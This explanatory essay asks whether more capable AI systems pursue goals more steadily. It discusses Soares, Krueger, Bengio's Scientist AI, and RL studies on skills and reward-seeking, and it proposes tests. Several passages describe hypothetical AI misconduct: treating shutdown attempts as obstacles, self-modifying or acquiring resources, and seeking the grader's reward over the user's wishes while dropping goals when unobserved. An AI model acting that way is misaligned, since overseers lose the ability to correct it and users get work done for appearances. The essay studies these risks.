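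Soares says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. By this definition, a chess program that wins however its opponent plays already "wants" checkmate, though only within the game.

With "want" defined this way, wanting is linked to success at long tasks almost by definition, as Soares admits. It is less clear how much follows from that link. A classical chess engine pursues checkmate relentlessly, yet a programmer can reverse its aim by editing a few lines, and it pursues nothing once the game is over. Success at a long task shows that something keeps the system on target while the task lasts, which could be a lasting goal of the system's own or a habit of rereading the instructions.

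Soares also argues that an AI system's target need not be the one its trainers chose. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and admiration. Satisfying these wants used to lead to descendants. Then people invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming at descendants as such. An AI system could likewise do well in training by pursuing a mix of things that correlated with reward. If it later overcame obstacles to get those things, it might treat people trying to shut it down as another obstacle. Soares calls the case vague and offers even less argument for this part than for the first.

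### Convergent rationality

In 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger discussed a broader idea called "convergent rationality". The thesis is that as an AI system's capabilities grow without limit, it becomes more and more rational, or more like an agent. The main argument is that the simplest solution to a complex enough task may be a policy that searches for ways to reach a goal. A table of replies works well for tic-tac-toe, but a table for chess would be impossibly large, while a program that searches for good moves can be short.

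Krueger gives the example of an agent that pursues reward but can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses about the world. It may be highly competent within that range. Convergent rationality predicts that with enough computing power and experience, the agent will find a way to widen the range, perhaps by acquiring resources or modifying itself. If that is right, a system deliberately built to be less than a full agent may not stay that way for long.

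Krueger thought the thesis was too loosely specified to accept or reject, and that it probably combined several claims nobody had yet separated. Krueger also didn't think that danger depended on it. A system could be less rational than people and still be far better than them at enough strategically useful skills to outmanoeuvre them.

Rohin Shah, who compared the two tic-tac-toe players, replied that capable systems probably would become goal-directed, but gave a different main reason. He argued that people want AI systems that help them achieve their goals, so they will build systems that pursue goals. This would produce the same trend, but people could stop it by building other kinds of systems.

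The two also discussed an agent that always cares about the next five seconds and nothing later. At noon it ignores everything after 12:00:05, but two seconds later it cares about what happens up to 12:00:07. It might carry out each five-second plan very well and still keep undoing what it had just set up. Shah agreed that it seemed less competently goal-directed than an agent with a fixed deadline. At least in principle, then, an agent can be highly skilled at every moment and still pursue goals very unsteadily, though it would be hopeless at long projects.

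### Agency in separate parts

Opponents of the thesis can point out that people already get the benefits of an agent without combining all its parts in one person or system. Those parts are a goal, an understanding of the situation, an ability to plan and a means of acting. Management consultants supply plans to a company whose goals they needn't share. A navigation app finds the fastest route and does nothing if the driver ignores it. An executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get into the house without wanting to burgle it.

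On this view, planning is a function that takes a description of the situation and a goal, and returns an action that should help achieve the goal. A better function returns better actions for any goal, without favouring one goal over another. Planning ability could therefore keep improving while the goal stayed in a separate piece of text that people could read and replace, much like the scores in a chess engine.

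Training may not preserve this division. A network trained to be a strong general planner might acquire aims of its own that distort its plans, much as a conflict of interest can distort an adviser's advice. The parts also depend on one another. Which facts matter depends on the goal, so a component that gathers information without access to the goal will miss some useful facts and waste time on irrelevant ones. Components trained together would probably work better than ones combined from separate sources, so developers competing on performance would have a reason to train the whole agent at once, even if a safer design in separate parts were possible.

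### An AI that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a design of this kind in 2025 under the name Scientist AI. It is meant to understand the world without trying to change it, and it has two main parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories T that might explain the data D and gives each a probability,

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(T)\,P(D \mid T),$$

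so that a theory gains weight by being simple and by having predicted the data well. The second part, an inference machine, answers a question about an outcome Y in circumstances X by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D).$$

Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI whose records fit two models of the world equally well. Treatment 1 works for 80% of patients in the first model and 40% in the second, while treatment 0 works for 20% in the first and 80% in the second. A Scientist AI would keep both models and, if it gave them equal weight, report a 60% chance of success for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. It would leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

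Several features are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. Training rewards accurate probabilities and never the effects of its answers on the world. The system also treats human writing as something to explain. From a forum post that praises a drug, it learns that someone praised the drug, then estimates the likely reasons. A model trained to continue the post would have to imitate the writer, and could pick up the writer's aims along with the style. With more computing power, the system's answers should come closer to the probabilities that the data support. If the design works, greater capability brings better predictions without any pursuit of goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to help scientists and to block other AI agents' actions when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

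Scientists also do experiments, which are harder to fit into this design. To recommend an experiment, the system has to compare how much it would learn from each option. If it does this once and a person decides what to do next, it has only answered a question. But if it chooses a thousand experiments in a row, orders the equipment and works around failed deliveries, it is pursuing knowledge in the sense that Soares describes.

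Requests for plans raise the same problem. Someone can ask a system which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, describe the result and ask again. Each answer is only a prediction, but the system and the loop together pursue a goal. A few lines of software could automate the loop, and many people would want that because waiting for a person to approve every step is slow.

This objection shows that having a safe predictor is not enough to prevent the creation of persistent agents. It does not show that the predictor itself starts to pursue goals, because the goal is in the request and the persistence is in the loop, where people can see both and switch them off. Whether a trained network would stay a pure predictor as it grew is a separate question, which depends on what training strengthens.

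### New skills or more reliable ones

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives language models new skills or only makes existing ones reliable. They studied training in which a program checks the model's final answer. They define a model's capability on a problem as the probability P that a single attempt is correct. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

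$$1 - (1 - P)^k.$$

Wang and colleagues put a problem in the "null set" if a model never solves it in 128 attempts, which means the model's true success rate is probably below about 2.3%. They put it in the "feasible set" if the model succeeds at least 12.5% of the time, or once in eight attempts.

A problem can be in the null set even though the model can do every step. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It then gets all five right 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the success rate on the whole problem rises to 16.8%, and the problem becomes feasible.

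To test this, the researchers generated problems in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. After training, 22.6% of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts became feasible, with an average success rate of about 60%. Success on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

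Wang and colleagues conclude that the training created new capabilities by strengthening old skills. Whether those capabilities count as new depends on the number of attempts allowed. A model with a true success rate of 0.24% has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but in 2,000 attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once. A tester who defines capability as the best a model can do with unlimited attempts would say that the model had the ability all along and that training made it reliable.

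On either reading, the models got better at longer problems without training on them, and nothing suggests that they became more attached to a goal. The problems had at most five operations and no unexpected obstacles. The success rate on each step also can't show whether the model understood the rule better or applied it more carefully.

The gains were uneven. Llama and Gemma models often became worse at operations they had already mastered, probably because training maximises the average reward, so a large gain in a weak skill can outweigh a loss in a strong one. Qwen models lost much less. A tester who estimated a model's abilities before such training would therefore need to estimate them again afterwards to avoid mistaking a lost skill for a lack of effort.

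### How a trait spreads in training

Researchers have also studied which tendencies reinforcement learning makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent, so that researchers can test claims about those pressures. A trait could be anything from a writing style to the habit of reasoning about what the grader will reward.

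The basic idea of selection in training fits in one line. Let p be the share of a model's responses that show the trait, and A the extra reward that these responses earn on average. In the simplest model,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p\,(1-p)\,A,$$

where η sets the speed of learning. A trait spreads if it is already present and goes along with higher reward. With the same advantage A, a trait found in half of all responses spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. If polite responses happen to be correct more often, training will make the model politer.

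Two recent papers found that such models predict real training fairly well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to separate changes due to selection from changes in the traits themselves. Here the traits were features of a model's internal activity. The researchers trained the model on school maths problems for 20 steps and prevented the traits themselves from changing, so that only selection could act. Whether a feature was associated with correct answers at the start predicted the direction of its change, although the size of the change differed between features.

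The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions for a much larger set of training runs. Knowing how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped but was not enough, because some behaviours became far more or less common during training. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. A related equation, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

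An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, because seeking reward can work across environments. Suppose a developer can run a million practice attempts. If they are split evenly among ten environments, each gets 100,000, which is plenty for learning tricks that work only there. With a thousand environments, each gets only 1,000, but a strategy such as "work out what the grader will check, and do that" can benefit from practice in all of them.

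The post explores this in a toy model. Each response either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, and each approach improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. In a single environment, the local skill may start out so common that it catches up before reward-seeking can spread. With enough environments, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

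The result holds only if reward-seeking brings some advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills. The post acknowledges that other assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. In the comments, one reader worried that the drawbacks of reward-seeking might outweigh its benefits if it depended on the local skills anyway. The same reader also noted that arithmetic works across many environments but is not a way of seeking reward, which seems more important here. Varied training could therefore favour general skills without favouring any general goal.

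Direct evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as training went on, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and reports no such effect. The replication was a course project, and the two models' training may have differed in length, variety and much else. The result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward, but it doesn't refute the prediction.

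A model that sought reward could pursue it very steadily and still look unsteady to a tester. It would pursue whatever goal it expected the grader to reward, and might drop that goal as soon as it believed nobody was grading.

### Why long tasks do not settle it

Rising scores on long tasks might seem to show that pursuit is getting steadier. Suppose a task takes n steps, and any mistake or loss of the goal ruins it. If the agent does each step correctly with probability s, and keeps its goal from one step to the next with probability g, the chance of success is

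$$P = (s\,g)^n.$$

The table shows two agents that fail equally often over 100 steps, and a third that is better than both.

| Agent | Step done correctly (s) | Goal kept (g) | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but easily distracted | 99.9% | 99% | 33% |
| Single-minded but clumsy | 99% | 99.9% | 33% |
| Skilled and single-minded | 99.9% | 99.9% | 82% |

If a developer's new model scores 82% where the old one scored 33%, the new model may be more skilled or may pursue its goal more steadily, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more in longer runs, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because slips and changes of goal can both vary from run to run.

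Mistakes matter less in real tasks, because an agent can often repair them. If the clumsy agent corrected nine out of ten of its slips, it would do about as well as the third agent. But an agent needs skill to notice a mistake and some persistence to go back and fix it. Soares's argument is about this kind of recovery, which is why capability and pursuit of a goal are hardest to tell apart in a long task full of surprises.

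### Predictions for tests that hold skill fixed

A better test would use a long task in which every model could do every step. For example, a tester could ask models of very different strength to keep a small shop's stock at a set level for hundreds of simulated days, with occasional surprises such as a supplier changing its order form. The tester would first check that each model could handle each surprise in isolation, including after a long, irrelevant history. Any remaining differences in performance would mostly reflect whether the models returned to the goal.

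If Soares is right about what long projects require, the models that do best on difficult projects elsewhere should also recover most reliably in the shop. The tester would have to measure more than progress toward the assigned goal, because a model could be steadily pursuing a different one. Convergent rationality also predicts that the gap between the abilities models have and the abilities they use will shrink as they become more capable, even if nobody trains them for persistence.

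If the opposing view is right, we should learn little about a model's persistence from its performance on difficult projects once we account for differences in skill. Its training and the software around it should matter more. A model might pursue a goal while a program restates it every day, then stop pursuing it when the reminders stop. A model that plans well should be able to write an excellent plan for any goal, yet start nothing when it has no goal.

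A different test for a Scientist AI would be to ask it the same factual question twice, and mention in only one version that a confident answer will get the system more computing power. A system with no stake in the outcome should give the same probability both times, and should continue to do so as it becomes more capable.

Researchers could test the prediction about varied training by training two copies of a model, one in a few environments and the other in many. They would use the same amount of computing for each and stop when both did equally well on a shared set of tasks. They could then give both copies new tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If varied training favours reward-seeking, the copy trained in many environments should more often do what the grader rewards. If it favours only general skill, that copy may solve more of the new tasks but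 should be no more likely to follow the grader over the user.

Someone who agrees with Soares could object that the shop is too easy. His argument concerns projects with hard, unforeseen obstacles, and a model might need strong steering only in those projects. A tester could meet this objection by using a hard project and supplying the solution to each obstacle as it came up. The agent would then only have to use each solution and carry on.
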